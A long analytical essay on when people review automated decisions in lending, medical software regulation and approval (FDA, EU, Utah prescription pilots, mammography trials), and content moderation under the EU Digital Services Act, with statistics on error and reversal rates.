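Lenders argue that manual review is expensive, slow and open to prejudice. The cost argument is stronger for small loans. If an officer costs £30 an hour, a 12-minute review costs £6, which hardly matters for an £8,000 loan but could exceed the profit on a £50 purchase paid for in instalments. The new directive makes this more important because it extends to credit below €200, including many "buy now, pay later" purchases. Lenders have to review these refusals only on request, which limits the cost.

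Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) found in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* that technology-based US lenders processed mortgage applications about 20% faster than others, without more defaults. The time that automation saves is mainly a reason not to review every application. If officers review only refusals, approved borrowers still get their money at once, and the only people who wait are those who would otherwise have received nothing.

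Prejudice is the most serious objection to human review. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied loan examiners at a high-cost British lender. They found bias against immigrants and older applicants when they judged the examiners' decisions by the lender's long-run profits, but not when they used the short-term measure by which the lender assessed its examiners. The examiners seem to have done what their employer rewarded, so changing the incentive might remove much of that bias without removing the examiners.

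Other evidence favours software, with reservations. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) that small US banks lent more to Black-owned businesses when they automated their lending under a pandemic relief programme. But the government guaranteed those loans, so the software didn't have to predict who would repay. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found that racial gaps in mortgage prices at technology-based lenders were about as large as elsewhere for one major type of loan, and smaller in some periods for another. Lenders also can't count on reviewers to correct biased software. In an EU experiment, lending and hiring professionals followed a discriminatory system's advice as often as a fair one's.

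German law now bars a score from using an applicant's name, age, sex or address, but an officer who reviews the refusal will probably see all four on the form. Even if she can only turn refusals into approvals, prejudice can still affect whom she helps. Suppose the software refuses 100 people from each of two groups, and she approves 20 from one and 10 from the other. Nobody is worse off than under the software alone, but she has created a gap between the groups. A lender could hide those personal details from her during the review and compare her reversal rates between groups afterwards.

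## When may medical software act without a clinician?

In the US, a company whose medical software works without a doctor usually has to show a regulator that the software's answers are accurate enough. A company that sells decision-support software to doctors has a commercial reason to explain the software's advice, because the software may not count as a medical device if the doctor can check the basis for that advice.

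### The exemption for advice a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
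- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Human review is therefore a condition of lighter regulation. The FDA doesn't check the accuracy of exempt software before doctors start using it, because doctors are supposed to judge each recommendation for themselves.

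But the Act's exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the advice, even if she never does. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and displays the patient's symptoms, his allergies and the guideline it followed. The program is exempt whether a doctor reads all of this or accepts every recommendation within two seconds. In SCHUFA, a case about credit scores, the EU Court of Justice instead made the outcome depend on how strongly lenders relied on the score in practice.

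The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and that the software point out missing or unusual patient data. Some makers may also need to run usability tests, which could show that doctors can follow the software's reasoning in a test session. But the guidance includes no recommendation to measure how often doctors do so a year after the sale.

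The one situation in which the FDA assumes that doctors won't review the advice is an urgent decision. Software for urgent decisions can't use the exemption, because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time and automation bias gets worse under pressure. This rule is sensible, but a doctor can be short of time even when the decision isn't urgent. In a six-minute routine appointment, she may have only seconds to review the software's reasoning.

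### What changed in January 2026

The FDA had interpreted the exemption more strictly in its 2022 guidance.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Regulated as a device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| Software that predicts a patient's risk of a particular disease | Regulated as a device | The same leniency for some long-term predictions, but not for a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
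| Software for time-critical decisions | Regulated as a device | Regulated as a device |
| Information the software may use | The kind that clinicians would normally discuss | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, had argued that some of its conditions had no clear basis in the Act. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the revisions as incremental. But Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA didn't seek public comment first.

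The change to single recommendations matters most for human review. A doctor who sees three antibiotics has to choose one, but a single recommendation becomes a default that the doctor can accept without considering alternatives. But the 2022 rule gave makers a reason to pad their lists, and adding two unsuitable drugs to a suitable one doesn't make doctors think harder. The new rule avoids this, though it lets the maker judge, at least initially, whether only one option is appropriate. The leniency is also only a stated intention, which the FDA could withdraw without a change in the law.

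### A diagnosis that no doctor has to confirm

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything wrong. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for this damage in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. It was never eligible for the Cures Act exemption because it analyses images. Staff at such offices usually can't interpret retinal photographs, so the maker had to show that the software worked without anyone there who could interpret them.

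The main study behind the FDA's decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after about four hours of training. The software then recommended either seeing an eye specialist or returning for another test in 12 months. Professional photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and experts at an independent reading centre judged those images without knowing the software's recommendation. The maker had set its targets in advance. The FDA's figures cover the 819 participants with usable results.

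| Experts' finding | Software referred the patient | Software said to retest in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild disease or none (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

The software referred 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly told 556 of the 621 others to come back in a year, a specificity of 89.5%. The published paper (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) gives slightly different figures of 87.2% and 90.7%. Both sets exceed the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The FDA authorised IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, making it the first device allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

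The 25 people the software missed would have gone home with a reassuring result that nobody would check. That is a serious drawback, but many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined at all. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered one group an examination by this kind of autonomous software at their diabetes clinic, and everyone completed it. In the other group, which had to see an eye specialist, only 22% completed an examination within six months, so for most of those patients the realistic alternative to the software was no examination.

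IDx-DR also answers only one question. An eye specialist looking at the same patient might notice glaucoma, which the software doesn't look for.

The maker of IDx-DR has said that it accepts liability for the software's wrong diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance for them. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should do the same. With exempt decision support, a doctor makes the final decision, so an injured patient would probably blame the doctor first. Moving liability to the maker gives the company that can improve the software a reason to do so. But the company's promise and the association's policy are not law, and a doctor who ignored a referral from IDx-DR could still be liable.

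### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

The EU has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, so an independent certification body has to assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The antibiotic program would need certification in the EU however clearly it showed the reasons for its recommendations. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation that would put some software in lower classes.

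ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a class IIb certificate in 2022 to report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit's plan for introducing it at a hospital removes human review in steps. The company first runs the software on old images, then has radiologists check its reports for a period, and only then lets it report alone.

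Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. It wrongly cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal images, only one of which showed a critical problem. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, compared with about 72% for the radiologists' original reports. At that sensitivity, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, or about 8% of all the images, which limited the time it could save.

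The 99.1% figure can mislead a hospital manager. The software cleared 130 images, ten of them abnormal, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong. The error rate was this high because nearly three quarters of the images in the sample were abnormal. If only one in ten were abnormal and the software performed equally well, fewer than one in 250 of its "normal" reports would be wrong. A hospital would need to know what share of its own patients' images are abnormal before deciding whether to do without the radiologist.

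### One radiologist or two?

European breast-screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used software to decide which examinations needed two readers, giving each a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

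The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results on cancer detection and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the other results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

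| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, are a harder test because they include cancers that screening missed. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The researchers set out to show that the AI method was not appreciably worse on this measure, and they did. The difference is too small to conclude that the AI method was better.

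This trial is the best evidence in medicine that a programme can safely cut human review, but it covers only the second radiologist's review, because a person still read every examination. The trial also gave the remaining reader the software's marks at the same time as it removed the second reader from most examinations. Single reading may therefore have caused some misses that the marks more than made up for.

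Removing the last radiologist from the low-score group would be a much bigger step. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same version of the software on past Norwegian mammograms. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The other 13% or so were in the group that would have had one reader in MASAI, and screening would have missed them if nobody had read those images. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%. The radiologists in MASAI had also been trained to read without AI, and the trial was too short to show whether such skills fade with years of AI use.

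### Utah relaxes review in stages

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. It asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Because it deals directly with patients, it doesn't fit the Cures Act exemption. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA signalled it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

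Reports of the pilot differ on how many cases physicians must review first. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets the number at 250 patients in total, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines can advance once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. With nine groups, for example, physicians would review 2,250 prescriptions before every group had advanced.

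Later pilots have stricter conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set numerical pass marks for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three pilots. In one of them, Nolla Health is allowed to issue first prescriptions for mild acne.

| Pilot | Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Next stage | Long-term review |
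|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original contract | One physician, for the first 250 patients; no pass mark | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | One physician, for the first 250 requests; over 98% agreement | The next 1,000 requests, afterwards; over 99% agreement | A random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | Two physicians, for every prescription; at least 95% agreement and no failure to stop when a safety rule requires it, over hundreds of cases | Weekly, afterwards | At least 10% each month |

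The physician starts as what Baum and Laux call a gate, but in the second stage she can no longer even stop a prescription before it goes out. If she finds a mistake then, the patient may already have taken the pills. Patients and pharmacists can still ask for a physician, and in Nolla's category of pilot, a severe adverse event also brings back full physician review. This rule for restoring review is an improvement, since most accounts of staged autonomy cover only how review ends.

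### What the first 250 cases can prove

Doctronic was still in its first stage in mid-2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians thought the software had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it didn't renew.

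Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its software agreed with physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% pass mark, although the pilots may count agreement differently. Disagreement doesn't always mean the software was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, notes that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the pilot's early months, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk or lower.

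These results are reassuring about common mistakes, but 250 cases can't rule out rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in n cases, a standard approximation puts the highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence, at

3 / n

For 250 cases that is 1.2%, or one serious error in every 83 renewals. Reviewing the next 1,000 as well would lower it to 0.24%. Both figures assume that the physicians would have noticed every serious error.

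Physician agreement is a reliable pass mark only if the physicians review carefully. The agreement rate is the share of the software's decisions that they don't override, so a physician who approves everything gives the software a perfect score. The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, which can expand the service once their review is no longer required. Utah has started an independent evaluation, which should help.

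Doctronic also says it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians often found it too cautious. Patients might well benefit, but a retuned system could make mistakes that the cautious one avoided, and the earlier agreement rates wouldn't apply to it.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the suspension of the pilot, which they had learned of only after it was running. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that physicians were reviewing every case in the first stage. This did not resolve the concern about later stages. The American College of Physicians objected to renewing prescriptions without a physician's review at the time of renewal, partly because a refill request can be a chance to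 notice that a patient is getting worse.

A physician's name stays on every prescription, even when she hasn't seen the case. Patients can still sue, and the state requires Doctronic to carry insurance against the AI's mistakes. According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for responsible physicians are "untouched". Under Doctronic's contract, however, the state licensing division agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber while relying on the software. She may reasonably want that protection, but it also weakens her incentive to check the prescriptions.

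### Is a trial safer than a doctor who is supposed to check?

Suppose software gives wrong advice in a share e of cases, and let s and d again stand for the share checked carefully and the chance that a careful check finds an error. Patients then get the wrong result in

e × (1 − s × d)

of cases. Suppose exempt software is wrong 10% of the time and a careful check catches 80% of errors. If doctors check half the cases carefully, 6% of patients get a wrong result. If they check a tenth, 9.2% do. Autonomous software with a 7% error rate would be worse than the first arrangement and better than the second.

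The regulator would know the 7% from a trial. For exempt software, it might know none of the three numbers, because the Cures Act doesn't require the maker to report them. For a narrow question whose answer experts can verify, such as whether diabetes has damaged a retina, proof before release is therefore a safer basis for a decision than review by a doctor when nobody has measured how many of the software's errors she catches.

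A trial's results apply only to the software version and the kinds of patients studied, as the two generations of mammography software and the Danish X-rays illustrate. It would also be hard to design one trial for a program that advises on hundreds of conditions. A doctor can respond to something the designers never considered, such as a patient who mentions on the way out that he has stopped eating.

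Regulators can test the software and still require a doctor's review. The MASAI trial measured radiologists and software working together, so its results include the effect of anything the radiologists missed. Utah could likewise measure how often its physicians catch errors by planting a few unsafe prescription renewals in each batch of 250 and blocking any planted renewals the physicians approve.

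## When does a person look at a removed post?

On a large online platform, a person usually looks at a removed post only if somebody complains. Software finds most rule-breaking posts and often removes them before a moderator sees them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, permits this. A platform must tell users when it automates a removal, but it has to involve a person only when a user contests the decision.

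### From upload to complaint

Suppose a woman uploads a video of police beating a man at a protest. The platform's software compares it with digital fingerprints of known illegal material and finds no match. A classifier, a program trained on past decisions, then estimates how likely the video is to break the rule against graphic violence. If the estimate is high, the software removes the video. If it is moderate, the software may send the video to a moderator, or show it to fewer people in the meantime. If it is low, the video stays up unless someone reports it. The platform notifies her of a removal, and if she complains, a person may watch the video for the first time.

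The platform can set its cut-off with the same kind of arithmetic as a lender. Write q for the probability that a video breaks the rules, H for the harm of leaving up a bad video and W for the harm of removing a good one. Removal does less harm on average when

q × H > (1 − q) × W, or q > W / (W + H)

If H is nine times W, the software should remove any video with more than a 10% probability of being harmful, even though nine in ten of the videos near that threshold are harmless. A high rate of wrong removals can therefore be deliberate.

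Some posts still go to people first. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, promises in its *Digital Services Act* that a person will review every user report and every appeal, while automated tools look for spam and other prohibited content. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) note in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that Snapchat uses no automation to review notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some prominent users' posts extra human review by default before removing them. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear difficult cases, found in 2022 that these reviews took more than five days on average, and that rule-breaking posts could stay up in the meantime.

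### How far does volume justify waiting for a complaint?

TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies roughly 35 billion uploads. Reviewing each upload for 30 seconds would take about 650,000 full-time moderators.

Volume is a weaker reason not to review removals. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions in the EU on its own initiative under its terms and conditions in the second half of 2025. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 9,600 full-time moderators, and TikTok had about 3,700. That would be expensive, and it would be hard to find enough moderators for the smaller languages, but a company of TikTok's size could conceivably do it. Many of these actions also concern spam and other trivial posts that would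 take less than two minutes to review.

Speed is probably a better argument for automation than volume. A live broadcast of an attack can spread widely within minutes, so a platform that waited for a moderator might remove it too late.

### The Digital Services Act, step by step

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons when it restricts a post or an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, cutting off its income and suspending the account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must cover the facts, the rule the content broke, how to challenge the decision, and whether the platform used automated means.

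The woman with the protest video might therefore learn that software both found and removed it, but she may not learn enough to argue with the decision. GFF, a German civil rights group, says in a complaint about YouTube that it often remains unclear why a post supposedly broke the rules, which makes it hard for users to contest the decision.

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People whose reports the platform rejected have the same right. Under Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This is the first stage at which the DSA requires human involvement.

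The requirement is looser than it may sound, because "supervision" could mean no more than approving a batch of recommendations from software.

A complaint form that doesn't let users add context can also make a careful review less useful. Slaughter and May report that in October 2025 the European Commission published a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions do not comply with the DSA. The Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain themselves or send supporting evidence. A moderator who rewatches the protest video without learning that it documents police violence may well make the same mistake as the software.

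Article 21 also lets users ask a certified dispute body outside the platform to examine a decision. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body's ruling doesn't bind either side.

Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to more serious restrictions. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had made a solely automated decision with significant effects when it reduced the visibility of a user's account, which he used professionally. Few deleted comments would have effects that serious.

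### How many removals are automated, and how many are wrong?

Platforms send their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database and publish totals in separate reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) describes a new common template that should make it easier to check the reports against the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for eight social media platforms, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, and found large mismatches.

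TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated, although its own report gave very high levels of full automation. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automated moderation elsewhere. X marked nearly all its decisions as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared. In its *TERREG Report 2025*, X describes a system that combines machine learning, fixed rules of thumb and large language models.

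The database also leaves out many decisions. YouTube reported 30 million own-initiative actions on user content but sent the database only about 170,000 statements for them. For most platforms, outsiders can't work out how often a person saw a post before its removal.

Platforms must also publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated tools, as the European Commission explains. Accuracy is nearly useless here, because most posts break no rule. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a tool that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but only 52% recall, meaning its tools caught about half of the posts they should have. YouTube reported 0.15% recall for user content, which is so low that it may reflect an unusual definition.

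Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, is more useful to someone whose post was removed. The table compares precision with the complaint figures in Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which were compiled from the platforms' reports. The estimates of wrong actions assume that human moderators made mistakes as often as the software.

| EU, second half of 2025 | Own-initiative actions | Stated precision | Wrong actions this implies | Complaints per 100 actions | Complaints reversed |
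|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 259 million | 97.6% | 6.2 million | 6 | 46% (7.1 million) |
| Instagram | 56 million | 97% | 1.7 million | 16 | 40% (3.5 million) |
| Facebook | 172 million | 96% | 6.9 million | 4 | 30% (2.0 million) |
| YouTube, including ads | 78 million | 86% (96% for ads) | 5.9 million | 9 | 10% (0.7 million) |

TikTok and Instagram reversed more decisions than their precision figures suggest were wrong, even though most users never complained. Some complaints concern suspended accounts or reports that the platform rejected, so the figures don't quite contradict each other. But TikTok's worldwide figures, which cover only removed videos, show a similar gap. Business Cafe reports that TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or nearly 5% of the number it removed. That is twice the error rate implied by TikTok's European precision figure, although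 the regions differ and people made some of the removals.

As with insurance appeals, reversals are an imperfect measure of errors, because people who complain may have stronger cases than those who don't, and a platform may restore a post it was right to remove. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) discusses having platforms re-examine complaints they have granted, which would show how often they make that mistake.

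YouTube's low overturn rate is harder to interpret. Its stated precision implies that about 14% of its automated removals of user content are wrong, yet it reversed its decision in fewer than 10% of complaints. Either people whose videos were wrongly removed are less likely than others to complain, or YouTube rejects some valid complaints, or many complaints concern ads, for which its precision is higher.

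YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions by very large platforms for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Article 23 of the DSA allows platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently abuse the system. This saves reviewers' time, but it lets a platform judge who has complained too often about its own decisions.

By February 2026, users across all platforms had contested 165 million decisions under the DSA, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission rightly presents the reversals as a success for users' rights, but they also mean that platforms made almost 50 million decisions that they later withdrew.

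### What an outside body finds

Very few disputes go to outside bodies. Maynard counts 14,989 submissions in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the outside disputes that reached a decision.

That figure doesn't mean that outside reviewers disagreed with the platforms 85.5% of the time, because some users win by default. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, may decide for the user when a platform fails to supply the disputed content within 30 days. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it did so in 72% of its 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Users won 88% of the time when those defaults are included, but the results were closer where its staff could review the content.

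| Decisions after reviewing the content | Number | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% |

These cases are a tiny and unusual sample. Still, if most of these users had complained to the platform first, a 52% overturn rate for removals suggests that the platforms' own reviews miss many errors. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether the platform followed its own policies, so the result doesn't depend on the reviewers preferring different rules.

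Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. When it doesn't, a default decision gives the user a formal win without anyone having looked at what she posted. Platforms also don't consistently report whether they have followed the dispute body's decisions. A suspended user can therefore go through every stage, and even win, without getting her account back or learning what she did wrong.

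### When the moderators went home

The pandemic created something close to a natural experiment. In March 2020, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter sent many moderators home, where some could not do their usual work because of privacy rules and the nature of the material, so the platforms relied more on software. YouTube's transparency reports give the results for the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly before the change, and the second quarter, which came after it.

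| YouTube, worldwide | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |

YouTube said in August 2020 that it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. In terms of the earlier formula, YouTube lowered its cut-off because it considered H very large.

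The share of removals that users appealed barely changed, perhaps because users didn't know that an appeal had become twice as likely to succeed. Some users also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube had stopped issuing "strikes", which can lead to the loss of a channel, for many automated removals. YouTube put extra staff on appeals, which may have increased the number that succeeded.

Facebook had almost the opposite problem with some content. It acted on 1.7 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of 2020 but only 911,000 in the second, a drop it attributed to having fewer reviewers. Appeals also fell sharply, but mainly because Facebook couldn't always offer them, so we can't infer anything about its error rate from that fall.

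The difference probably comes from how each platform handled doubtful posts. YouTube let its software remove more of them, which took down harmless videos. Facebook relied on people to confirm many self-injury cases, so those posts stayed up when reviewers were unavailable. Having fewer reviewers can therefore lead to more harmless posts being removed or more harmful ones staying up, depending on what happens to posts that nobody has time to review.

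Both changes partly reversed as reviewers returned. YouTube's removals fell to 7.9 million in the third quarter, and its product chief, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that human moderators were again making some of the decisions. Instagram acted on 1.3 million posts containing suicide and self-injury content in the third quarter, up from 277,400 in the second. The comparison is imperfect because lockdowns changed what people posted and platforms were introducing rules on Covid misinformation at the same time.

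### Replacing moderators with AI

The cuts of 2025 and 2026 differ from those of 2020 because the companies chose them and don't plan to reverse them. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its latest report, a fall of 41%, according to Social Media Today. The number has recently levelled off, rising by 64 since the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review.

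In August 2025 TikTok put hundreds of moderation and safety jobs in London at risk. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using technological advances. Some of the lost jobs went to other offices and contractors, so not all of the fall in European staff represents work taken over by AI.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation contractors as AI took over more of their work, such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. People would still make the most consequential decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Like the DSA, this plan has people review decisions mainly when someone contests them or the stakes are high.

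Fewer moderators could weaken even that stage. TikTok had about 3,670 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025 and handled 15.4 million complaints. If each moderator worked 900 hours in those six months, all of it on complaints, they had about 13 minutes for each one. If they spent a fifth of their time on complaints, they had less than three minutes. Three minutes may be enough for a short video with an obvious mistake, but not for a dispute about satire in a regional dialect.

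The law gives regulators only indirect control over staffing. The DSA requires very large platforms to report their moderation staff by language and to reduce systemic risks, if necessary by changing their moderation resources, but it sets no minimum number of moderators. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, expects large services to resource and train their moderators but doesn't set a headcount either. A platform can therefore cut staff as long as it can defend the results, and it would defend them using the figures that don't match.

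### The case against more human review

Moderation can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by US moderators who said that viewing violent and sexual material had damaged their mental health. Reviewing every removal would expose more people to the worst posts, including many that software can identify reliably. This is a good reason not to require a person to look at an exact copy of a known abuse image, but it has little bearing on a removed joke or a disputed news report.

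Delay matters most for posts that spread quickly. In simulations by Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*), removing illegal posts within hours reduced exposure much more than removing them later. But platforms also remove a lot of old material. Trujillo and colleagues found that the median time between a post's creation and the decision to restrict it was 372 days at Pinterest, so waiting another day for a moderator there would rarely make much difference.

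Human reviewers also disagree about whether a comment is hateful, and the same person may decide differently on another day. Software applies its rule more uniformly, though it can misjudge a dialect or a kind of joke every time. Meta said in January 2025 that it would more often require several reviewers to agree before it removed something. This should reduce arbitrary decisions, but paying several reviewers for each decision multiplies the cost.

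Meta's changes that month also suggest that reducing wrong removals may lead to people seeing more harmful content. Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. For less serious violations, it stopped searching for posts automatically and began to wait for someone to report them. By its own count, enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, a proportional increase of more than a quarter, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to avoid mistakes.

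Such a change often helps some people and harms others. Fewer users lose harmless posts, but the targets of abuse have to see it and report it themselves. They already do much of this work. The Slovak group digiQ appealed to Appeals Centre Europe about hate speech that platforms had left online. The centre found that the posts broke the platforms' rules in 84% of the cases it could review. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had escaped automated filters or never been assessed. A rule requiring a person to review every removal would not have led a moderator to review any of these posts, because the platforms had not removed them.

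## What happens when reviewers must justify disagreeing with the machine?

Many review forms require reviewers to give a reason for rejecting the machine's recommendation but not for accepting it. This creates a presumption that the machine is right, even when a person formally makes the decision.

Suppose a loan officer has read a refused applicant's file and puts the chance that the software's refusal is wrong at b. Write L for the blame she expects if she leaves a wrong refusal in place, W for the blame if she overturns a correct one, and k for the trouble of writing the reason. Overturning the refusal is better for her when

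b × L > (1 − b) × W + k, or b > (W + k) / (L + W)

If L and W are both 10 and she doesn't have to give a reason, she overturns any refusal that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If the effort of writing a reason counts as 4 on the same scale, she has to be 70% sure. If following the software also protects her from blame, so that L falls to 6, she has to be 87.5% sure. The form also makes careful reading less worthwhile, because every error she finds brings extra work.

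### Kentucky recommends release

In 2011 Kentucky introduced a presumption that favoured defendants. A court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrested person arriving at the jail, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. The judge can demand money or grant what Albright calls "lenient bail", which requires none. The state's risk tool awarded points for factors such as missed court dates and pending cases. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the level but not the points.

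From 8 June 2011, state law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who wanted to set money bail despite the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

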